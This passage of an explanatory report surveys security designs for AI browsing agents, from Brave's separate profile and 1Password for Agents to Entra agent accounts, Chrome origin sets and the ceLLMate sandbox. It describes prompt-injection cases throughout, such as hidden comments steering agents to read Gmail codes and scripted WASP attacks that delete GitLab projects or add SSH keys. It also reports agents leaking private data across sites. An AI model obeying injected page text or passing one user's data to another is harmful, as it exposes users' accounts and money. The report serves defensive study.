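| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords |

If an injection succeeds, an agent that can read another origin's content and type into a page can move data between sites. The attack on Atlas also worked in reverse, with an embedded page stealing data from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because advertisements are often embedded pages, and the page around one might be someone's email.

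The researchers' simple injection attempts failed against Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet because the models refused to follow instructions in the page. The researchers were not trying to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals are little evidence of how these products would fare against a determined attacker. They also showed that Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside a page. Instructions in an embedded frame led it to alter the surrounding page, though only after the user confirmed.

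These results only partly reflect default settings, because the researchers switched Atlas to its logged-in setting, which persists once chosen, and let Claude for Chrome act without asking each time. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, which shows what an agent sometimes does but not how often. They used only their own test sites, so they never measured what an agent could do in a real mailbox or bank account. They also did not compare inherited sessions with scoped tokens on the same tasks, which would show how much less useful an agent is with a narrower credential.

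Data can cross between sites without an attacker. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from pages it had read earlier. An agent with that kind of memory may retain private information after the user logs out of the site it came from. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such leaks and found that agentic browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy in ordinary use as well as under attack.

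Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft, which partly funded the work through gifts, sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity and OpenAI had declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. Kohlbrenner advised that even fairly savvy users should not trust these agents in a browser that contains their credentials.

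The university describes Firefox AI Mode as the least risky product tested and the most limited. When the user clicks its summary button, Firefox sends the model the text of the page without any embedded frames. A hidden comment might still distort the summary, but the model can't open Gmail. A summary would have been enough for the person reading Reddit, but Firefox AI Mode can't help with tasks such as paying a plumber.

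## Brave's separate profile: an agent that starts with no logins

Some months after its engineers demonstrated the Reddit attack on Comet, Brave released its own browsing agent, which starts without any of the user's logins. The feature, called AI browsing, is part of Leo, the assistant built into Brave's browser. Its design is close to the separate browser instance that Trail of Bits recommends.

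### A second set of cookies

When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a new browser profile for the agent. This profile does not share cookies, logged-in state, caches or other site data with the user's ordinary profile.

In this new profile, the attack hidden in the Reddit comment fails even if the model obeys every instruction. The agent opens Gmail and finds a login page, so it can't read the one-time code. It can't reply on Reddit either, because it isn't logged in there. The profile also weakens the Trail of Bits attack that logged a user in to an account the testers controlled, because that login would be stored in the agent's profile and not in the browser the user types in herself.

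A deceived agent in an empty profile can still do some harm. It can give the user a false summary, submit a public form or open a URL that contains something from her request. If she included her home address so the agent could compare delivery prices, an attacker might obtain it.

Brave also stops the agent from opening the browser's settings, unencrypted pages and sites that Safe Browsing flags as dangerous. The agent works in a visible tab, and the user can pause it. A second model, the "alignment checker", compares the agent's proposed step with the user's request. The checker does not receive the web page directly, which makes it harder for a page to manipulate but also limits what it can detect. If the agent proposes to pay $175 to an account number, the checker has no invoice to compare the number with. Brave warns that a malicious page can still attack the checker by shaping the output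 of the agent's model. The separate profile keeps the user's other logins out of reach even if both models fail.

Brave first offered AI browsing in Nightly, its test build. The feature has been available in all release channels since 5 May 2026, but users must still turn on an experimental setting. Brave supports it only on desktop and plans versions for phones. The company pays double its usual reward for security flaws found in the feature. It describes complete isolation as the safest approach "for now".

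### Atlas's logged-out mode and its successors

OpenAI's Atlas browser offered similar protection as an option. In its logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. In the logged-in mode, the agent used the user's open sessions and paused on sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. Brave's AI browsing has no equivalent of the logged-in mode.

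Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026) and moved its functions into two other browsers. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app, and the other, the cloud browser, runs on OpenAI's computers. Both keep their own cookies and don't use the user's everyday browser.

However, a ChatGPT user can easily leave this isolation. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when its Chrome extension can use a session that is already open. In October 2026, OpenAI extended this Chrome integration by letting users give ChatGPT control of their own tabs (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*).

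OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT began with a stricter rule than Brave's. In July 2026 it worked only on public pages and stopped whenever a site required a login. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggested tasks such as checking whether a restaurant had a table, finding flights for certain dates and requesting quotes from businesses through public forms. A logged-out agent can therefore do a fair amount of useful work, though most of it is gathering information.

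OpenAI dropped the rule within weeks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes how, on 25 August, OpenAI let subscribers on some paid plans sign the cloud browser in to websites. The user types her password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires. Because the browser runs remotely, the agent can keep using her account after she closes her laptop.

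Claude's desktop app also has its own browser, separate from the one the user normally uses. When it first opens, it offers to import her cookies so she can stay signed in. She can choose which sites to include, but all of them are selected by default. If she accepts the list unchanged, the agent gets all those sessions at once, which gives it much the same authority as if it had inherited her logins directly.

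### The invoice task, one login at a time

In Brave's new profile, the agent cannot look for the plumber's invoice until the user signs in to her mail there. The tasks it can do for her and the harm it could cause then depend on which other accounts she signs in to there.

| Accounts open in the agent's profile | Help with the invoice | What a deceived agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Look up the plumber's public website | Mislead the user, or send out details from her request |
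| Mail | Find and read the invoice | Read or send any message, and use password-reset emails to enter other accounts |
| Bank | Pay, if she supplies the payee and the amount | Pay someone else, unless the bank's own checks stop it |
| Mail and bank | Find the invoice and pay it | Everything in the two rows above, with strangers' emails to prompt it |

Each login gives the agent full authority over that account, because the site issues the same kind of session in the new profile as in the old one.

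She could reduce the danger by using the two accounts separately. After the agent found the invoice, she would sign it out of her mail, start a new conversation, sign in to the bank, and type the payee and the amount herself. The model would then have no stranger's email in its context when it could make a payment, but she would have done most of the work of paying the bill.

Logins also accumulate in the agent's profile, because Brave keeps the profile after the user closes its window. To remove them, the user has to clear the data or delete the profile. Someone who uses the agent every week and never does this could end up with a second profile logged in to most of her accounts. In its guidance for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI suggests avoiding sensitive logins or logging out when done, but a user who logs out has to sign in again for the next task.

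Signing in can be the hardest part of using an agent that starts with no logins. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get the cloud browser's login to work at all from Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the attempt, and other times the controls froze or no login panel appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer managed to log in to one site with a simple username and password, and to another after solving several CAPTCHAs. Brave's agent runs on the user's own computer, so it may run into fewer of these problems, but a bank could still treat the new profile as an unfamiliar device.

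### 1Password for Agents: signing in without showing the password

A password manager stores a user's logins and fills them in for her. 1Password (2026), a company that makes one, launched 1Password for Agents on 22 October so that AI agents could use stored logins without seeing them. The first agents it supported were Meta's Muse and the Grok bot, according to McNeal (2026), in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*. The company's security documentation for the Claude version describes the process in detail:

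1. **Pairing.** The user connects the Claude and 1Password desktop apps once. 1Password checks Claude's code signature, which shows who published the app, and gives each later agent session its own cryptographic keys.
2. **Request.** When the agent reaches a login page, it asks for access and may add a short reason. 1Password treats this text as an untrusted claim and uses it only to look for matching logins and to show the user what the agent wants.
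3. **Approval.** The 1Password app displays the login it has found. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse, and she confirms her choice with a fingerprint or similar check.
4. **Filling.** The app sends the approved login in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password or one-time code and submits the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
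5. **Return.** Claude learns whether the login succeeded and carries on in the user's account.

The extension fills a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it. If a hostile email sends the agent to a fake bank login page, 1Password will not fill the bank password there. While the agent controls a tab, the extension also hides its usual suggestions, so the agent cannot click one to get a login the user has not approved.

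These measures keep the password out of the model's input and the conversation, where someone might later find it. They also prevent an attacker who deceives the agent from copying the password and later logging in from another computer. 1Password's Claude version does not yet support passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key, and logins through another service such as Google may not work.

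1Password does not control what the agent does in an account after the site accepts the login. Its security documentation lists this as an accepted risk and leaves that conduct to the agent's own safeguards. Once the user had approved the logins for her mail and her bank, a forged account number in an email would be as dangerous as if she had typed both passwords herself.

The agent's access to an account can outlast 1Password's time limits. 1Password discards its temporary copy of the password when the agent finishes, or after nine hours at most, but the website decides how long the session lasts, and that can be much longer. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes access as ending with the task. This is true of access to the stored login, but finishing the task does not log the user out of the site.

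The approval step also protects only accounts the user isn't already logged in to. Claude's version of the integration works through its Chrome extension, in the browser where she has her own sessions. If she is logged in to her mailbox there, the agent never reaches a login page, and 1Password doesn't prompt her for approval. In an empty profile, the agent would need her approval before it first entered any account, so a password manager and a separate profile are more useful together than either is alone.

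Approval can also outlast the task it was given for. Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI has let its dots, assistants that keep working between chats, sign in to websites with saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money. A dot could find a plumber's invoice, but the user would have to make the bank transfer. OpenAI enforces this rule without the bank's involvement.

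### Asking permission site by site

Many agents ask before they use a new website, but Brave has decided against this, at least for now. It argues that repeated prompts with little context "train users to ignore warnings", and it asks the user only when its models detect a potentially risky action. Brave bases this argument on its experience developing a browser and gives no figures. Yee objected to security by admonition on similar grounds more than twenty years earlier. Neither Brave nor Yee reports how often people approve a browsing agent's requests without reading them.

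Other companies have accepted the risk of tiring users with approval prompts. Claude in Chrome uses site-by-site approval, and ChatGPT's cloud browser prompts the user about each new site by default. OpenAI also offers an "Auto approve" setting, in which ChatGPT assesses the site and stops only if something looks unsafe, and an "Always allow" setting, which OpenAI advises against. "Auto approve" interrupts the user less but makes her rely on automated judgement, as Brave's checker does.

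A site prompt helps most when the user doesn't expect the agent to visit that site. If she had asked for a summary of a Reddit page and the agent tried to open Gmail, she would have good reason to refuse. For the invoice, she expects the agent to visit her mail and her bank, so she would approve both, and neither prompt would show that the account number was forged. A search for a weekend in Lisbon might produce a dozen prompts about hotels and airlines, nearly all of them harmless. Brave's worry seems most justified here, because after so many prompts she could easily approve the next one without reading it.

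Brave can leave these prompts out with less risk than Comet could. Opening an unfamiliar site in an empty profile exposes very little, and the user has to sign in before the agent can see anything private. Signing in is a decision about one site, and users are less likely to do it by reflex than to click "Allow". The protection is weaker on later visits, when the session may still be open and the agent can return without asking. A prompt shown only before the agent re-enters a logged-in account would cover that case without interrupting the user on public pages.

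Relying on a model to decide when to ask also has a drawback. If Brave's checker misses a harmful action, the user sees no warning, whereas a rule that always asks about a new site does not depend on recognising the attack. Brave's approach also does not eliminate repeated requests. Its help page tells users whose agent keeps asking for permission to expect this for sensitive actions.

Prompts from different products can also add up. A person using 1Password with Claude may have to let Claude's extension open a website and then approve the login in 1Password. The second request is easier to judge because it names the account and appears when the agent needs to log in. But she can only approve or refuse the login, so she can't let the agent read her mail without also letting it send mail.

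## Giving the agent an account of its own

People who hire a human assistant seldom give him their own passwords. They share a folder, copy him into an email or add him to a project, and he works from his own account. A user can likewise give an agent its own account. The site can then identify the agent as the one acting and check each request against the agent's permissions instead of the user's.

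Giving an agent its own account is easiest in workplaces, because their software already has shared folders, groups and administrators. Even so, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that let any program holding them use a service.

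### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Organisations that use Microsoft's software keep their accounts in a directory called Entra, which also issues the tokens that let those accounts use Outlook, Teams and other services. Entra Agent ID adds accounts for agents. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) was extending it to agents from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing them, though a registered agent may not have a mailbox or user account.

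An organisation starts with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant. Each agent deployed from the blueprint gets its own agent identity, so the assistants for two regional sales teams would have separate identities. An agent identity is an account for software, but some services accept only user accounts, the kind that people have. For those services, the organisation can give the agent a user account as well. With the right licences, this account comes with a mailbox, file storage and a place on the organisation chart. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered agents with their own user accounts only in a preview programme.

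In Microsoft Entra, every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group who answers for its purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. It may also have an owner, usually a developer, who handles the technical side. If the sponsor leaves, Entra transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager.

Neither of the agent's accounts has a password. The agent obtains its tokens through the blueprint, which holds the credentials, so an attacker can't trick the agent into typing its password into a fake login page. But agent identities can't use Entra's sign-in pages or its single sign-on, and Microsoft tells developers to connect them through APIs instead. These identities also work only in the directory of the organisation that created them. An agent that operates web pages therefore can't use its Entra identity to log in to a supplier's portal as an employee would.

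The agent can open only what someone has shared with it. According to Microsoft, sharing a file or folder gives the agent access until somebody revokes it. Adding the agent to a Teams channel gives it access to every existing post and file, and any added later. Administrators can grant access more directly, for example to one or a few mailboxes, but they cannot give the agent's user account a privileged administrator role.

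Entra's audit log records actions by the agent's user account alongside those of employees and marks them with a field called `agentType`. With an inherited session, the log would show only the employee. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail and files, does not distinguish agents from people, so an investigator has to match it against the sign-in log. Knowing which agent acted also doesn't reveal who asked it to, although on some platforms Agent 365 records what the agent was asked.

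A colleague can revoke the agent's access to a single file by unsharing it. A sponsor, owner or administrator can disable the whole agent, and an administrator can disable every agent made from one blueprint or block all agents in the organisation. Employees keep their own access in each case. Microsoft warns that blocking all agents can push teams towards less transparent kinds of account. For forgotten agents, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the product's documentation, lists an optional policy, in preview, that notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

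### A collaborator on GitHub

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and discussing code, has a simpler arrangement that predates browsing agents. A person can register a machine account, which GitHub defines as one used only for automated tasks. She accepts the terms on its behalf, gives an email address for it and is responsible for what it does. Unlike an Entra agent, the machine account can log in on the ordinary website, so she can sign in to it from an empty browser profile and let a browsing agent work there.

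The machine account has no access to her private projects, which GitHub calls repositories, until she invites it. GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository* describes two levels of access, owner and collaborator. If she makes the agent a collaborator on one repository, it can read and change the code there and edit or delete comments. It can't open her other private repositories, and only the owner can delete the shared one or make it public.

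Collaborator access is still too broad for many tasks. On GitHub, the owner of a private repository under a personal account cannot give a collaborator read-only access, so an agent meant only to answer questions about the code can also change it. To grant narrower access, she has to move the repository to an organisation, a type of account intended for teams.

Comments and uploads appear on GitHub under the machine account's name. The author's name on a code change is weaker evidence of who made it, because Git, the underlying software, lets whoever makes the change enter any name. The owner can end the agent's access by removing the machine account from the list of collaborators. This doesn't affect her own login, but the agent keeps any code it has already downloaded.

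### Authority that builds up in the agent's account

Sharing a file with an agent comes close to Yee's security by designation. Someone who deceives the agent cannot make it open the user's other files, because its account has no access to them.

An agent with its own account still has ambient authority within it, because the agent doesn't specify who granted the access it is using or which task it needs a file for. This hardly matters while the account holds one shared folder. But Microsoft describes such agents' access as "persistent, accumulative", and after a year in an office, an agent might have access to files from finance, personnel and several sales teams.

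The agent can then become a confused deputy even without an attacker. Suppose a finance manager shares a salary spreadsheet with the agent so it can check a budget. A month later, a colleague who cannot open the spreadsheet asks the agent what the manager's team earns. If the agent answers, it uses the manager's access to fulfil the colleague's request, much as Hardy's compiler used its licence from Tymshare to write to a file that a customer had named.

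Microsoft warns customers about this and advises them to "treat agents as public collaborators". Its sensitivity labels protect a file but not the agent's summary of it. For its own Sales Development Agent, Microsoft filters out unrelated material before the model receives it. Agent 365 does not impose such a filter on other companies' agents, so their developers have to build one.

This leak is harder to cause when an agent acts on behalf of the person asking, which Entra also supports. The token identifies both the user and the agent, and the agent can see only what the user can see. It could not have opened the salaries for the colleague. The drawback is that the agent starts with access to everything the user's permissions and the token's scopes allow, while an agent with its own account starts with almost nothing. A separate account is therefore safest when it serves one person or one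 narrow job.

An agent's account can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Many organisations have groups whose members Entra selects by rule, and membership may bring access to applications and files. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test of a common rule that admits every full member of an organisation. The rule matched an agent's user account created minutes earlier, because the directory listed the agent as a member, like an employee.

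Adding the condition `user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null` to the rule kept the agent out and the employees in. A version with empty quotation marks in place of `null` excluded everyone. The test shows that an administrator who wrote a sensible rule for people could admit an agent years later without changing anything. It covered only one demonstration directory, so it does not show how many real agents have gained access this way.

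Permissions carry over to an agent's account more readily than restrictions do. Organisations use Conditional Access, a set of rules in Entra, to refuse sign-ins from certain places or devices. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, rules that an administrator applies to "all users" do not cover agents' user accounts. Until someone writes separate rules for agents, a new agent might therefore receive the files that every employee can open without having to satisfy the same sign-in rules.

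Organisations can slow this build-up by making grants expire. Entra lets administrators bundle permissions into packages with an end date, and the sponsor must request an extension and get it approved. In November, Microsoft (2026) also began a preview of temporary, just-in-time access for agents. A stricter solution would be to create a new account for each task and delete it afterwards. That account would have little more access than the task needed, so its limits would be close to those of a capability. But somebody would have to share the right things with each new account, and any account that needed a mailbox would also need a licence.

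### Sites with no place for a second account

Outside the workplace, many sites don't let users share part of an account the way they might share a folder at work. An online shop typically gives each customer one login, which covers her orders, addresses and saved cards. She can't give another account access only to the tracking for one parcel. An agent with its own account on such a site would be a separate customer, unable to see her orders.

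Terms of service can also limit how many accounts she may have. GitHub is more accommodating than most sites, but a human must still create each account. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes GitHub's ban on accounts registered by "bots". Another ConductAtlas record quotes a limit of one free machine account per person, in addition to a free personal account. Someone with three agents would have to pay for more accounts or let the agents share one, giving each the access meant for the other two.

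Lending the agent an existing account may also break a service's terms. ConductAtlas lists a clause in Tinder's terms about sharing an account with another person. A Perplexity clause forbids some business users from making their individual accounts accessible to third parties. A software agent may not count as a person or a third party under these clauses.

Sign-up checks are another obstacle. Many services text a code to a phone number. The user can supply her own, but a site may reject a number already linked to another account. Banks also have to identify their customers. Revolut, a financial app, tells people without a social security number that they may still be eligible for a limited account. An agent, however, has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, so it cannot become a bank's customer, and any account it uses must belong to a person or a company.

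Even if the agent can open its own account, the task may depend on something tied to the user's. For the weekend in Lisbon, an agent could buy a ticket from its own airline account and enter her as the passenger, but it could not use that account to spend her loyalty points or change a flight she had booked through hers. The same applies to returning a purchase, renewing a prescription or disputing a bill, because the relevant record belongs to the user.

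### Reading the invoice without paying it

A user can fairly easily share a plumber's invoice with an agent that has its own mailbox. How much else the agent can read depends on how the user shares the invoice.

| What the user does | What the agent can read | What follows for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the invoice | That message and its attachments | She has to find the invoice herself |
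| Copies the agent into her reply to the plumber | The whole thread and its attachments | The plumber learns the agent's address and can write to it |
| Shares a folder of bills | Everything in the folder until she stops sharing it | The agent can find later bills if she files them there |
| Gives the agent access to her mailbox | All her mail, including password-reset messages | The agent can search for the invoice itself |

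Only the last option saves her from having to search or file, but it brings back much of the danger of an inherited mail session. The agent's actions would at least appear under its own name, and she could end its access without logging herself out.

Payment is harder because her bank does not recognise the agent's Entra or GitHub account, and a personal bank account seldom lets a second user pay just one bill. Business accounts are often more flexible, and a company may be able to add a user who prepares payments for someone else to approve. That would suit an agent well, but the bank will usually expect the user to be a named employee.

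At home, the agent can read the invoice, check that it is for no more than $180 and send the user the amount and the account number. She then pays it herself, unless she has opened a separate payment account in her own name and put money in it for the agent to spend. If she pays it herself, she has a chance to catch a forged account number that the agent missed, although she may copy the number from the agent's message without comparing it with the plumber's earlier bills.

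## Narrowing a live session: Chrome's origin sets and the ceLLMate sandbox

An agent with its own account can't return the user's parcel or change her flight, because the site keeps those records in her account. Instead, the agent can work in her logged-in session while software in the browser blocks some of its actions. This doesn't require the website to offer a new kind of account or credential. Google has built such software into Chrome to limit which sites the agent can use. ceLLMate, built by researchers at UC San Diego and the company AI Sequrity, limits individual actions within a site, such as placing an order.

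### Readable and writable origins

In Chrome's auto browse feature, Google's Gemini model reads pages, clicks and types in the browser using the user's logins. Google first offered the feature only with its most expensive AI plans. In December 2026, it extended the feature to a cheaper plan in the United States and India, as McNeal reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026).

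*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a limit on this agent called Agent Origin Sets. In the full design, Chrome keeps a list of readable origins and a list of writable origins for each task. The model can read content from both, but the agent can click and type only on writable origins. Chrome doesn't send the model embedded frames from origins on neither list, such as unrelated advertisements.

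Suppose the user asks the agent to find a recipe on one site and put the ingredients in her basket at an online supermarket. The agent needs only read access to the recipe site but needs write access to the supermarket. A hidden instruction in a reader's comment might still make the agent buy the wrong ingredients, but it could not make the agent post on the recipe site or open her mail, as long as the lists contain only what the task needs.

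A separate component, the gating function, decides what goes on the lists. The model that plans the agent's steps reads web pages, so an attacker can influence it, but the gating function never receives untrusted page content. When the planning model wants to open a page on a new origin, a second model receives a description of the proposed step, without the web page, and judges whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Chrome adds the origin to the list and opens the page only if this model approves. If the planning model wrote the address itself, a fixed rule also requires the address to be known and public.

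Chrome applies the same relevance check when a page sends the browser to a new origin, which should catch a redirect like the one to Gmail in Trail of Bits' audit of Comet. The rule about known addresses is meant to stop the agent from leaking data by writing it into an address.

The relevance check is still a model's judgement, and an attacker can try to influence it indirectly. If the user asks for the cheapest kettle, a fraudulent shop looks relevant, though the attacker would have much more trouble making the user's mailbox look relevant.

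Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a password from Google Password Manager. The model never has access to that password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message. That pause depends on software recognising what a click will do, so it is less reliable than the site check, which only looks up an address.

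### What Google has released

The first release was simpler than the design. Parker explained in December 2025 that it tracked only the writable set because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected people's tasks before tuning them. A few months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read embedded frames from other origins, as expected without a readable set.

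Google's later description does not settle whether that list has arrived. In August 2026, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, wrote that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", without distinguishing reading from writing. Chromium (2025), the open-source code from which Google builds Chrome, gives more detail. One version of the file that controls the agent's features has these default settings:

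| Check | Default |
|---|---|
| Control the agent's movement between origins | On |
| Ask the user before opening a sensitive site | On |
| Enforce a blocklist that Chrome downloads | On |
| Confirm each new origin with Google's server or the user | Off |
| Let the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly | On |

The last two settings look looser than Parker's design, in which no origin joins the list without approval. Comments in Chromium also describe a trial mode that queries the server about each new origin and only logs the response. Google can change such settings remotely, so the defaults don't show what any particular copy of Chrome does. Google has clearly released both a writable list and prompts for sensitive sites, but it is unclear how strictly Chrome checks new origins, or whether it enforces the readable list at all.

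### Full access within an allowed site

For the invoice task, the agent needs the user's mail and her bank, so both have to be writable. The other ten accounts would stay out of its reach if the gating function worked. An agent that found a password-reset email could read it, but would need approval to follow the link to another site.

Within the mailbox, the origin list doesn't distinguish searching for an invoice from deleting a year of correspondence. It also wouldn't stop Trail of Bits' attack on Instagram, which never left the site. Chrome's other checks might interrupt the agent before it sent a message, but they would be less likely to catch a less obvious change, such as a new rule that forwards her mail to a stranger.

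An origin can also be large. For example, a shop may keep reviews, orders, addresses and saved cards on the same one. A Chromium setting, off by default, would loosen the limit further by grouping origins into sites, so that approval for `mail.google.com` would also cover `drive.google.com`.

Berschadski explains that an employer's restrictions on an employee's access to company data also apply to her agent. These restrictions stop the agent from doing more than she can, but don't limit it to the task she gave it. Her Chrome browsing history also marks the pages that the agent opened in the background, which helps her check its work afterwards, but the agent's visits still look like hers to the websites.

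Google's engineers have since proposed finer limits for agents that other companies make. Many of these agents control the browser through protocols designed for software testing, on the assumption that the controlling program is trustworthy. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), the engineers want to add a "restricted session" to one such protocol, WebDriver BiDi. The agent would start with only default permissions and ask for more. A list would specify the origins it could visit, the commands it could send and the browser events it could receive, either everywhere or in certain tabs. The user could withdraw a permission or stop the agent at any time.

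The proposal is at an early stage. According to its own technical documents, if the user lets an agent click on a page, the browser can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes her data.

### Why ceLLMate checks requests

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the semantic gap. A user thinks in terms like "read my email but don't delete any", while the agent's program sends commands like "click at position 246, 1023". Clicking the same position might open a message on one page and delete it on another, and a button's position may change with the window size. A rule about positions would therefore be useless, and a rule about button labels would fail if the page changed between the check and the click.

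Blocking a command doesn't work well either, because an agent can usually reach the same page another way. When Meng and colleagues forbade a Browser Use agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

The ceLLMate sandbox checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends when the agent clicks or types. For example, an attacker whose SSH key is added to an account on GitLab, a code-hosting site, can access the account's code. To add the key, the browser has to submit it in a POST request to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys`. That request is the same whether the agent clicked a button, pressed Enter or followed a misleading link, so the sandbox can block it without understanding the page.

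ceLLMate does this in a Chrome extension, which examines each request from the agent's browser session and allows or blocks it. The extension needs to know what each request means, and for that it uses an agent sitemap. An ordinary sitemap lists a website's pages for search engines. An agent sitemap lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a name and a short description. The website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write policies about the named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition.

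### A purchase under $50

Suppose a user asks an agent to view her Amazon basket and buy the contents if the total is under $50. Meng and colleagues' example sitemap for Amazon includes three actions relevant to this task.

| Request | Name in the sitemap | Result for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET the basket page | ViewCart | Allowed |
| POST a change to the basket | UpdateCart | Blocked, because the task doesn't need it |
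| POST the order | PlaceOrder | Allowed if the total is no more than $50 |

ceLLMate gets from the user's sentence to these rules before the agent opens any page. A language model reads the request and lists the sites it mentions, in this case only `amazon.com`. The model then receives the policies available for Amazon, picks the smallest set that covers the task and fills in the number 50. It works only from her request and the policy descriptions, so hostile text on a web page can't influence its choice. A dialog shows her the policies and the limit, which she can correct. After she confirms them, they stay fixed until she changes them.

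The agent then goes to the checkout. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension recognises the PlaceOrder request and compares the total with her limit. It allows an order for $46 but blocks one for $64, even if an attacker has fully taken over the agent.

A limit on each order would still let the agent check out two baskets at $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count matching requests and allow only one. Macaroons have a similar weakness, but they need the payment service to keep the count, while ceLLMate stores it in the browser.

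Reading the total from the page is also risky because the agent could change a quantity and order before the page updates, and the extension would then compare the old total with the limit. Amazon disables its checkout button during such an update. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues added a program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes.

The design also assumes that the agent only clicks, types and opens pages. An agent that could run its own code inside a page, as Claude for Chrome did in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, might rewrite a $500 total as $40 just before ordering. Amazon's server stores the real total, so a limit that Amazon itself enforced would not have this weakness.

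### Twelve attacks on GitLab

Meng and colleagues tested the sandbox with tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on browsing agents. WASP's own attacks were too weak to test a defence properly. When the team reran them, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against each of the other models.

The team therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. For each of WASP's 12 attacks on GitLab, they wrote a script that carried out the attacker's steps directly, without a language model that might refuse. The scripts tried, for example, to delete projects, steal access tokens, add the attacker as a collaborator and register an SSH key.

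The user's harmless task in these tests was either to comment "we are working on it" on an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) or to upvote one. ceLLMate's model correctly chose policies for reading and writing issues, and with those in force, the extension blocked all 12 attacks.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, since the scripts gave the attacker complete control of the agent. It doesn't show what share of attacks ceLLMate would stop in practice, because every attack in the test required an action that the policy forbade. WASP also includes attacks on Reddit, most of which make the agent post phishing links or abuse. Meng and colleagues left these out because posting a comment was a legitimate action there and only its content was harmful, which means ceLLMate would have let such comments through.

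They measured the delay with 11 scripted navigation steps on GitLab, repeated 30 times. Without ceLLMate, the steps took 13.93 seconds. The delay grew with the length of the sitemap:

| Entries in the sitemap | Time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.94 seconds | 7.25% |
| 200 | 15.35 seconds | about 10% |
| 300 | 16.02 seconds | 15% |

A user would hardly notice an extra second or two, because an agent usually waits far longer for its model to generate the next step. The extension also used about 25 megabytes of memory. Scripts drove the browser in both the attack test and the timing test, so neither measures how often the sandbox would make a real agent fail at its task by blocking a request it needed.

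### When the model picks the wrong policy

The protection depends on choosing the right policies. Meng and colleagues tested policy selection with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025.

| Kind of site | Tasks | Correct policies | Correct policies and values, where the task had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 97–99% | 81–97% of 32 tasks |
| Travel | 36 | 94–100% | 100% of 5 tasks |
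| Code hosting | 24 | 96–100% | No such tasks |

The lower retail scores are less alarming than they look because the model had often left out a minor value, such as the quantity in a request to add one hair dryer to the basket and then change it to three. This mistake might stop the task, but it wouldn't raise a spending limit.

The test conditions were favourable, however. The researchers wrote the policies themselves and rewrote tasks from an existing benchmark to name the site naturally and include realistic limits. Each task involved only one site. The invoice task involves two, and a model that chose correctly 95% of the time for each site independently would get both right only about 90% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still depend on the descriptions that policy authors had written.

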